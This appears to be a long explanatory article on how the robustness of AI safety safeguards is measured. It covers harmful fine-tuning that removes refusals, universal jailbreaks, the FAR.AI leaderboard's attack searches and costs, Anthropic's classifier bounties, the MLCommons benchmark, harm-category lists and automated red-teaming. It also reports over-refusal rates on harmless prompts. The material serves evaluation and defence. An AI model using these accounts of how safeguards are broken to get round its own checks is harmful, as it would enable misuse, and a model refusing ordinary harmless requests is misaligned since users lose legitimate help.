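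Weaker retraining distinguishes defended models from undefended ones better than full-strength retraining does. Hossain and colleagues tried a defence called Booster on a Qwen model and attacked it with a much weaker version of harmful fine-tuning. The harm score was 0.07 with the defence and 0.56 without it. At full strength, the same type of attack raised the score to at least 0.82 for every version they tried, defended or not.

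That suggests measuring how much retraining it takes to break a model, instead of how harmful the model is afterwards. This measure would also be closer to Bhardwaj and Poria's idea of depth, but it has no agreed unit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers could measure retraining in training steps, amount of text, computing power or effort, and that the result is sensitive to the training settings. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it survives thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, but independent testers have broken the best defences within several hundred.

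Chance also affects the harm score. Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with only the random seed changed, and in the most extreme case the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. That range is slightly wider than the gap between the best and worst of the seven retrained models in 2023. Anyone comparing two models this way would need to retrain each several times.

### Models that refuse and models that don't know

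Retraining can reveal a larger difference between a model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge and a model that never had it. Developers can aim for the second kind by filtering the training data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that models trained on filtered data resist adversarial fine-tuning far better than models that developers try to fix after training.

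Casper and colleagues conclude from the evidence so far that this protection can last when developers filter out a whole scientific field, but not when they filter for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Retraining is therefore likely to give nearly every capable model the same bad result on hate speech, but it may reveal differences between models on biological weapons. A single score across all categories would hide this distinction. Microsoft researchers found in 2026 that retraining a model on one harmful request can make it refuse less often in many categories, but a model willing to answer in every category may still be unable to help in some.

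However, a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still be misused if it can look that knowledge up. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained without knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when researchers supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. A test of what the weights contain therefore has to include the tools an attacker would give the model.

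### Developers' worst-case tests

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Other developers had estimated the possible harm of an open release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will download the released version and alter it. They set out to do what an attacker with technical expertise and a large computing budget would do.

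The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and its general abilities stayed intact. The attack success rate was then no longer informative, so they measured how capable the model was in biology and cybersecurity after further training to make it as dangerous as possible in each. On one biology test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained model scored above human experts. On debugging laboratory protocols, the retrained model still scored below experts, even after training aimed at that weakness.

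For this purpose, it no longer matters whether retraining reveals harmful abilities the model already had or teaches it new ones. An attacker with the weights can do both, so Wallace and colleagues deliberately did both. The test estimates the most that someone could get out of the model, but it provides very little information about how good the original safeguards were.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with models attackers could already use. It did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. On some biology tests, it did slightly better than the best open-weight models of the time. They hadn't retrained those other models, so they probably underestimated them and overstated gpt-oss's advantage. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

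These tests remain rare, and there is still no standard procedure for them. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a related method used on the open-weight model of that name, released the same year. The developers test each release candidate alongside an "abliterated" copy, whose refusals they have removed by editing the model's internals rather than by fine-tuning. The tests cover weapons, dual-use knowledge, disinformation and child sexual abuse, a wider range of harms than OpenAI covered. They are meant to confirm that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, whether or not it is inclined to refuse.

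Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, want worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning to be a necessary step before any frontier open-weight release. They argue that the worst case matters even though few people could retrain a large model themselves, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for anyone with suitable hardware to download.

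### Hosted services

Suppose two companies run the same model, one behind good filters and the other with none. A retraining test would give both the same result, even though the first service might block nearly everything that the second lets through. Tse and colleagues therefore assess a proprietary model as its provider deploys it, with its refusals, instructions and monitoring in place. They assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it.

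A company that hosts a model can still use retraining to learn what its filters have to block. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as a proxy for the most an attacker might obtain through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Such a test would also indicate what could happen if someone stole the weights.

Outsiders can run the test on a hosted model only if the provider sells fine-tuning. Bhardwaj and Poria could include ChatGPT in 2023 because OpenAI had recently opened it to fine-tuning. Several providers have now sold it, and *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro were all vulnerable to this retraining. But providers may screen the training examples that customers upload, in which case a failed attempt could mean that the screening worked and the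 model's own safeguards were never tested.

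## The view that one widely effective attack can serve as the test

Few outsiders can retrain a hosted model, but anyone with an account can send it prompts. Some red-teamers therefore search for one attack that works on nearly every harmful request in a set, and judge the model's safeguards by how hard that attack is to find.

A single harmful answer may be a fluke of one request's wording. An attack that gets answers to dozens of different requests can't depend on the details of any one of them, so it points to a general failure. FAR.AI calls such an attack a "reusable key" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

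A serious misuser would also want one widely effective attack. Someone trying to make a weapon has many questions to ask, and having to find a new trick for each would slow them down and give the company more chances to notice. A reusable attack also spreads easily, because many unskilled people can copy what one skilled person finds. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Low-skill attackers got past the newer model's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A tester doesn't need a large grid of attacks to conclude that those safeguards are poor.

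Searching for a working attack also lets testers rank models by how much time or money the search takes, even when all of them eventually break. Hours and dollars are easier to understand than amounts of retraining.

### What "universal" means to different testers

A universal jailbreak, unlike Bhardwaj and Poria's universal probe, has to work on many requests, usually against one particular model. Testers differ on which requests it must work on, and how many.

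The red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute works with most of the leading AI companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about that work, Davies defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets users carry out harmful processes requiring many interactions with the model. The information it extracts must be accurate as well as harmful. He distinguishes this from getting a model to say something toxic once. His definition has no numerical threshold.

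Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of target queries in a specific domain. In the paper's tests, participants tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight queries, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models wrote a list of criteria for each query and graded the answers against it. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

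Cunningham and colleagues use several thresholds, though. Their definition of a universal attack requires answers to a majority of the eight queries, which means at least five. They call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to more than five, and their main claim about their best system is that no attack got answers to all eight. An attack that got seven answers would be universal by their definition without contradicting that claim.

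FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses more requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counts as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, so it can qualify with about 54 successes in one domain and none in the other four.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed grading how widely a jailbreak works instead of classifying it as universal or not. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the draft, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026. Scores for scope run from zero, for a jailbreak that works for only one action or target, to three, for one that works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber misuse without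 a redesign. Separate scores cover how easy the jailbreak is to find and how much it adds to what an attacker could already do.

None of these definitions covers all harm categories. An attack that unlocked every chemistry request but failed on everything else would count as universal under FAR.AI's definition, and could under Anthropic's if the queries were about chemistry. None of the sets tests hate speech, fraud or self-harm.

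Timm and colleagues argue that their results should matter beyond the five domains. Developers have put the most effort into safeguards against biological weapons and hacking, so a model that fails there is probably vulnerable elsewhere too. That is plausible, but a model that resists every attack on biology isn't necessarily safe in other domains, because it may just have a good biology filter.

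Davies's distinction also limits the argument about serious misusers. Someone building a weapon needs many answers from a model, but a single threatening message or hateful post can do harm by itself. Someone who wants just one doesn't need a reusable attack, so a model could be very hard to break with a universal attack and still produce such content fairly often.

### When the ranking depends on the prompt

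The simplest version of this view is to run one effective attack on every model. The experiment that led Bhardwaj and Poria to reject attack prompts shows how this can fail. They tried three attacks on their 200 harmful questions. One was a role-play prompt that had worked on a wide range of models, but it did poorly against Claude, so they found another prompt that worked better there. The table gives the results for the six models with more sophisticated training.

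| Model | Plain question | Role-play prompt | Prompt found for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.0% | 72.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 65.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude 1 | 4.5% | 17.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude 2 | 4.5% | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 1.0% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% |

A tester using the role-play prompt would conclude that Claude 1 was much safer than ChatGPT, while a tester using the other prompt would conclude the opposite, by an even larger margin. Sampling error on 200 questions is a few percentage points, far too small to explain the reversal.

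However, models from the same company behave alike. Under both prompts, GPT-4 did a little better than ChatGPT and Claude 2 did better than Claude 1, although some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. So although one fixed attack is a poor way to compare companies, it may be a reasonable way to compare two versions of a model, provided the developer hasn't trained against that attack in the meantime.

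If a tester counts only the more successful attack on each model, ChatGPT scores 72.8% and Claude 1 scores 74.0%, which is nearly a tie. The four Vicuna models, which had no safety training of their own, score between 87.5% and 93.0%. This ranking looks more sensible than the one either prompt gives alone, but it is fair only if the tester searched equally hard for attacks on every model. Bhardwaj and Poria looked for a prompt that suited Claude and don't report doing the same for Llama-2-chat, so Llama's low scores may partly reflect less searching.

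Newer models also change rank depending on the attack method. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's 2026 tests of 15 closed models from five companies, which used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks that developed over a conversation. Claude models had the lowest attack success rates on single prompts, in the low single digits, but their rates rose to between 11% and 16% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%. For more than half of the models, the two rates differed by at least 15 points.

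A model's settings can matter as much as the attack. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest conversation success rate, 88%, with its reasoning mode off, and turning reasoning on roughly halved that rate. A published score therefore has to be reported with the model's settings as well as the attack.

These results make it hard to defend a single prompt as a universal test. A better version of the test would use the same search for every model, rather than the same prompt, and record how much effort it takes to find an attack that works on each.

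### Measuring the effort of a search

The UK AI Security Institute has measured safeguards by how long experts take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the effort experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies reports an increase of about this size, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The institute's team still broke every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have given both models the same result.

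Davies also found that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes the improvements to engineering work on safeguards, and a measure of safeguards ought to reflect that work more than general capability.

The longer times in the institute's figures, though, apply to the best-defended models and only to "certain malicious request categories". A model that takes seven hours to break in one category may take far less time in another.

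Anthropic's tests show how much the choice of unit matters. Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties for attacks on successive versions of the filters around Claude. The oldest version checked inputs and outputs separately. The next used an "exchange classifier", which checked the output together with the request that produced it. A two-stage version used less compute by sending only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

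| Filters | Queries sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |

The exchange and two-stage classifiers did equally well on the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities. The two-stage classifier did better on the number of attacks that got answers to all eight queries, but worse on discovery time. Participants took an average of 33 hours to find a high-risk vulnerability in it, less than they needed for the exchange classifier. The same kind of search therefore supports three different conclusions about which system is harder to break. The bounties and questions also changed between the two tests, and participants reported their own hours.

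The number of vulnerabilities is also small. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the oldest filters, 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Even if every query were an independent try, there would be about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, automates much of the search, so the outcome depends less on who is looking. The main results cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

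The team assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. They adapted most of them, because companies tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate in public. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, which the team sampled in two ways. In the random search, a program drew 1,000 combinations without regard to which techniques usually work. In the expert search, one experienced red-teamer put together 500. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to any model or domain, so every model faced the same ones.

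Half of the 360 harmful requests, which the team calls attacker goals, ask for technical information that is dangerous in itself, without stating any bad intention. The other half are less technical but openly harmful. Outside specialists reviewed the technical requests and agreed less often about those on chemistry and explosives, where the same information may have legitimate uses. To count as universal, an attack has to work on 75% of all the requests, with both kinds combined.

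Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would take 540,000 attempts per model, so Timm and colleagues screened the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests from a domain and dropped it for that model and domain unless it succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, again requiring success on at least half, and ran those that passed on all 72 requests in the domain. This screening loses few good attacks. If the eight requests were typical of their domain, an attack with a true success rate of 75% would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time.

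### How reliable the count is

Three automated evaluators judged each response. One rated how far the model complied, another checked whether the response addressed the request, and the third rated how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response counted only if it passed all three.

The team checked these judgments against human labels for 600 responses, then re-examined every disagreement. The evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses as successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones. A false report of a universal jailbreak is therefore unlikely, but the evaluators may well miss a real one.

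Those misses could keep effective attacks below the 75% threshold. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail. In biology, where the evaluators missed a third of successes, even an attack that worked every time would average only 67%. Some attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass the biology threshold, so the misses can't be spread that evenly. But the counts are probably too low, and probably more so in biology than in cyber, where the evaluators missed 11.4% of successes.

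Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models. The miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were indeed similar, at 24.7% and 23.0%. For the strongest models, the human labelling is the best check. The sample included 100 random responses each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and none of the 200 counted as a successful jailbreak after the second review.

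### What the searches found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert search (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Both searches also failed to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The gap between these models and the two that broke is too wide for any plausible judging error to close. This is useful evidence for a buyer who needs to know whether a model's safeguards are roughly up to its competitors' standard.

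The searches are less informative about the difference between Grok and Gemini. The random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok as on Gemini. The stronger attacks in the expert search again separated the models less well, with 77% universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini, a ratio of 1.7.

The two searches did find similar patterns of weakness. Each produced ten success rates, one for each of Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains, and the rank correlation between the searches was 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and didn't uncover a different kind of weakness. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a cheap automated test, and it contrasts with the reversals in 2023. However, both searches drew on the same 67 techniques, requests and evaluators, so a search with unrelated techniques could still produce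 a different order. Even among the 67, some techniques raised success rates in every domain on both models, while others helped only in some combinations of domain and model.

Most of the jailbreaks the random search found were universal in only one domain. The expert search found many more that worked in three or more. But on Grok 4.5, the most vulnerable model on the leaderboard, neither search found an attack that passed the threshold in biology, so none of the 448 universal jailbreaks for that model can have covered all five domains FAR.AI tested.

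A single total can hide differences between domains. The expert search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and its total under random search was higher. These results give someone worried about biological weapons a reason to prefer Grok 4.5, but not someone worried about explosives. Developers can strengthen safeguards in one domain separately, for instance with a filter trained on that subject.

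In biology, the random search also failed to separate the four main models. It found no universal jailbreak on any of them, so the estimated cost is more than $14,200 for both Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.

### What the dollar figures measure

The average cost in the table is what FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker may need only one, and many of the jailbreaks may be small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tests one candidate at a time and stops at the first that works:

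cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. The estimate also counts each near-duplicate as less than a full success, because an attacker is less likely to come across one idea repeated ten times than any one of ten different ideas.

The two calculations can give very different results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber at $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. The second calculation puts it at $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok broke, with chemistry the lowest at $102. The ranking of domains therefore depends on the formula, but Grok remained the cheapest model to break, followed by Gemini, under all the settings that Timm and colleagues tried.

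Both figures depend on what the company charges for its model, so a price rise would make a model look better defended even if its safeguards stayed the same. They also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues say the costs are meaningful as comparisons but don't show what attackers in general would pay.

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get practical help with weapons of mass destruction or hacking. FAR.AI chose attacks that other companies already defend against in their products, so a model that fails is behind the state of the art. Passing doesn't certify that a model is secure. Used this way, a search for universal jailbreaks is a good test for bad safeguards, because one confirmed success shows that the safeguards in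 that domain are inadequate.

FAR.AI said it would update the leaderboard as new models came out, but in November 2026 its launch post still gave the July results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has figures for newer models, but these instead measure the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures don't show whether one attack would work on most requests. Attackers can also try more than once, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker's chemical and biological results get worse under sustained pressure.

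### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no universal jailbreak does not show that none exists. The bounty programme for Anthropic's two-stage classifier produced no attack that got answers to all eight queries, despite 569,000 attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues add that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same caution applies to Anthropic's later production system, which underwent more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without anyone getting answers to all eight.

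FAR.AI's searches left out the methods most likely to succeed against the two most robust models it tested. Every attack was fixed in advance, apart from the request it carried. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be particularly effective on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are evidence of resistance to common attacks, but they provide little information about resistance to attackers who use these stronger methods.

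A zero in FAR.AI's count also doesn't mean that the model never gave a harmful answer, because an attack that worked on 70% of the requests in every domain wouldn't be counted. Franco's tree search, which adapts to each request, got harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 on about 5% of requests across ten categories. That rate is enough for someone who needs only one answer, though it is far below what a universal jailbreak would achieve.

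A score of zero also doesn't show that the safeguards are well judged. All 360 of FAR.AI's requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would also score zero. Cunningham and colleagues checked for excessive refusal separately and found that Anthropic's production filters flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Getting past a model's safeguards can make it less competent, so the answers from a successful attack also need to be checked for accuracy. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Such an attack may produce detailed but wrong answers. FAR.AI's evaluators look for relevant and specific content but don't test whether it is accurate, so some of its universal jailbreaks might not meet Davies's definition. Timm and colleagues cite newer research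 suggesting that this loss of ability disappears in more capable models, and they plan to test for it in later editions.

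## The view that only a grid of harms and attacks will do

FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks produces no score for fraud, hate or self-harm. Trying more attacks on the harms it does cover wouldn't produce those scores. Some researchers therefore argue that testers have to test every harm category with many attacks and report the result for each combination separately.

A model may fail to recognise a kind of harm, or it may recognise the harm in a plain request but not in a particular disguise. A developer might have a filter that catches disguised questions about pathogens but nothing comparable for fraud. A test that uses only one attack or covers only one category would miss weaknesses that appear with other attacks or in other categories. A full grid would show the developer what to repair and let a buyer concentrate on the harms that matter most to them. Maple and colleagues add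 that a benchmark meant for purchasing, release decisions or regulation must state why each attack and harm is included or excluded, and what remains uncovered.

### The MLCommons results

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark follows this design. It compares how eight open-weight models respond to 264 seed requests with and without an attack applied. The attacks come from a classification that groups single-prompt jailbreaks by how they work, with eight categories divided into seventeen mechanisms. Version 1.0 includes at least one attack from each category, but one category has no result because the automated judge couldn't handle its attack.

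The harm categories and the standard for judging responses come from AILuminate, MLCommons's general safety benchmark, which has more than 24,000 prompts in each language it supports. Maple and colleagues argue that earlier jailbreak studies usually used their own definitions of harm, so nobody could compare their baselines with an ordinary safety score.

The main measure is the resilience gap, the fall in the share of safe responses when testers add attacks:

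resilience gap = safe responses to plain requests (%) − safe responses under attack (%)

Across all models and categories, 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack, a difference of 7.57 percentage points.

| Harm category | Resilience gap (points) | Unsafe when asked plainly | Unsafe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
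| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
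| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The attacks narrowed the range across categories from about 19 points in the plain rates to about 8 in the attacked rates. Maple and colleagues explain that the categories models refuse most reliably have the most refusals for an attack to bypass. They also suggest that categories with high plain rates had less room to rise, but this is less convincing because a category at 20% could still rise by 80 points. Some of the differences in the plain rates may come from the choice of requests, which were not a random sample of each category.

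The narrow range across categories under attack counts against the grid, because it suggests that the choice of category matters less than the choice of attack. The best evidence for the grid would be cells whose results differ from what the category and attack averages predict, but MLCommons hasn't published results for individual cells.

MLCommons was concerned that detailed results could help attackers choose a model and a method, and it also lacked reliable margins of error for those results. Maple and colleagues expect never to publish results for indiscriminate weapons in more detail than an average across all the models. However, child-safety experts told them that separate results for each model would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, so they expect to publish those in future. The most detailed grid may therefore be available only to developers and authorised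 reviewers.

### Models that did better under attack

Only Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, all among the larger models, did better under attack and so had negative resilience gaps. GPT-OSS 120B had a small positive gap of 3.3 points. The three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer had an average gap of about 21 points. The average across all eight models was 7.57, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero, and the overall figure describes neither group well.

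The figure for the smaller models may be too high because the researchers used one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, to choose the most effective version of each attack and to write the prompts for one attack. Leaving out that attack would lower Qwen's unsafe rate by less than ten points.

Some of the negative gaps may come from models that failed to understand the disguised request. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold for attacks that put a request into code. A model that can't read the code gives a harmless reply for reasons unrelated to safety. A more capable model understands the request and may answer it, unless its safety training covers coded requests. A low success rate for these attacks can therefore reflect either good safeguards or poor comprehension.

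A negative gap doesn't mean a model is hard to jailbreak, either. Struppek and colleagues got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards almost every time with a public jailbreak. They used different requests and judged responses differently, but the contrast is too large to ignore. An average over eleven attacks can look reassuring even when a twelfth would succeed almost every time.

The judge's mistakes add uncertainty. On human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The labels were also imperfect. Nine reviewers agreed well on a first batch of 40 responses (0.88 for the final verdict), but a single person labelled the remaining 819.

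The judge's error rate on safe responses must have been lower in the benchmark itself. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of safe responses there, it would have classed at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, but it classed only 18.65% of the responses to attacks as unsafe. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than the typical response in the benchmark.

Even a much lower error rate could matter, because responses to attacks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. If the judge wrongly flagged an extra 8 or 9% of safe responses under attack, that alone could produce the average gap of 7.57 points. An error of that size would not easily explain the gap of about 21 points among the smaller models.

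MLCommons also grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model. Maple and colleagues hope this will offset some of the error common to all models, but it doesn't remove the effect of false alarms. Suppose two models have true unsafe rates of 5% and 20%, and the judge catches 83.6% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The measured rates would be about 14% and 25%, so a fourfold difference would look less than twofold.

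### What "all harm categories" could mean

A grid covers only the categories on its list, and the lists differ. A working group from many organisations developed AILuminate's twelve categories, which are the eleven in the MLCommons table plus specialised advice. AILuminate covers only harms that a judge can recognise in a single response, so it leaves out harms that build up over repeated conversations.

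Its categories are broad. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, uses twelve categories with the same names and adds elections and the abuse of tools that run code. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reproduces Llama Guard 3's definitions, in which non-violent crimes include fraud, theft, drug offences, labour trafficking and hacking. If a benchmark defines the category this way, a model with excellent protection against hacking and none against fraud can get a middling score that is accurate for neither.

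Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *ALERT*, use a finer list of 32 categories in six groups, drawn from two earlier research lists and new AI regulations. They divide weapons into five categories and hate into eight. This detail let them find that several models, including GPT-4, gave unsafe responses about cannabis. Whether that counts as a failure depends on local law, so they suggest that testers choose categories to fit it.

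ALERT has no separate category for child sexual exploitation, defamation or copyright. It puts fraud, a common form of misuse, in an "other crimes" category with gambling violations, plagiarism and arson. Its overall score also gives more weight to categories with more prompts, so a model can do badly in a small category without lowering its score much.

Other lists rely more on law and policy. AIR-Bench draws on government regulation and company policies and has 45 or 314 categories, depending on the level of detail. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) argue that even this list lacks depth on national security. They found that 20 of its categories related to US law, and only some of those concerned security. They similarly criticize SORRY-Bench, another broad benchmark, for relying on laws about AI rather than wider security law.

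Their own benchmark covers ten subjects based on US and international law, including chemical weapons, terrorism and fraud. They left out hacking, partly because they found it hard to set an objective threshold for a harmful answer. Security specialists working from different sources can therefore disagree about whether to include hacking, even though it is one of the most widely discussed misuses of AI.

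Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate red-teaming datasets. They argue that the people who build a dataset decide which harms to include and what counts as success, so harmfulness isn't a fixed property that a test can discover. Dataset builders may also overlook who is using the model and in what circumstances.

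A claim to cover "all harm categories" is incomplete unless it specifies the list of categories. Longer lists help, but they don't make benchmarks comparable, because each benchmark divides harms differently. For example, a score for "non-violent crimes" can't be split into separate scores for fraud and theft.

### A harmless counterpart for each request

FORTRESS, from the data company Scale AI, also tests for excessive refusal. Human red-teamers wrote 500 harmful prompts and gave each a harmless counterpart on a similar subject. In one pair about a famous robbery, the harmful prompt asks how criminals could repeat it with modern technology, and the harmless one asks for an account of what happened.

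Experts also wrote between four and seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, asking whether the response contained particular kinds of dangerous help. Three judge models answer the questions, and the majority decides each one. The risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Knight and colleagues tested 26 models released between May 2024 and April 2025, including these four:

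| Model | Risk score (0–100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of all 26 models, but it refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o1 was somewhat riskier and refused about a quarter as many. A grid of harmful requests alone would rank Claude first without showing how often it refuses ordinary users' harmless requests.

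The harmless prompts in these pairs can drop the adversarial framing, so the pairs test only whether a model avoids a subject. Maple and colleagues say that in future work they may test separately for refusals that the framing triggers.

### Filling the grid automatically

Writing varied attacks by hand for hundreds of cells is slow. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) automated the work by adapting a method from evolutionary computing. They made a grid of ten harm categories and ten attack styles, with room for one prompt per cell.

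At each step, their program picks a prompt from the grid and chooses a different cell to improve. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's harm and attack style, and the target model responds. A judge model then compares this response with the response to the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps the prompt that produced the more unsafe response. The program chooses cells with weak attacks more often than cells that already have good ones.

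Moving prompts between cells is important because an attack that works for one crime can be adapted to another. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed this step, the search found fewer successful attacks.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. This method is good at finding weaknesses, but like heavy retraining, it doesn't compare models well because they all end up with similar scores. Recording how many steps each cell took might distinguish the models better.

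Researchers also need a way to measure how varied the attacks are. Earlier methods counted the words that prompts had in common or compared numerical representations of their meaning. But two prompts can use very different words for the same trick and harm. Wang and colleagues instead use a grid of 154 cells, which crosses Llama Guard's fourteen harm categories with eleven attack styles. They measure coverage, the share of cells that contain at least one prompt.

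One method trains several attacker models, each specialising in certain styles. An attacker earns a high reward only if its prompt uses the requested style and produces an unsafe response in the requested category. For three small open models, this method filled 96–98% of the cells in a grid of harm categories and styles, compared with 40–66% for Rainbow Teaming on the same grid.

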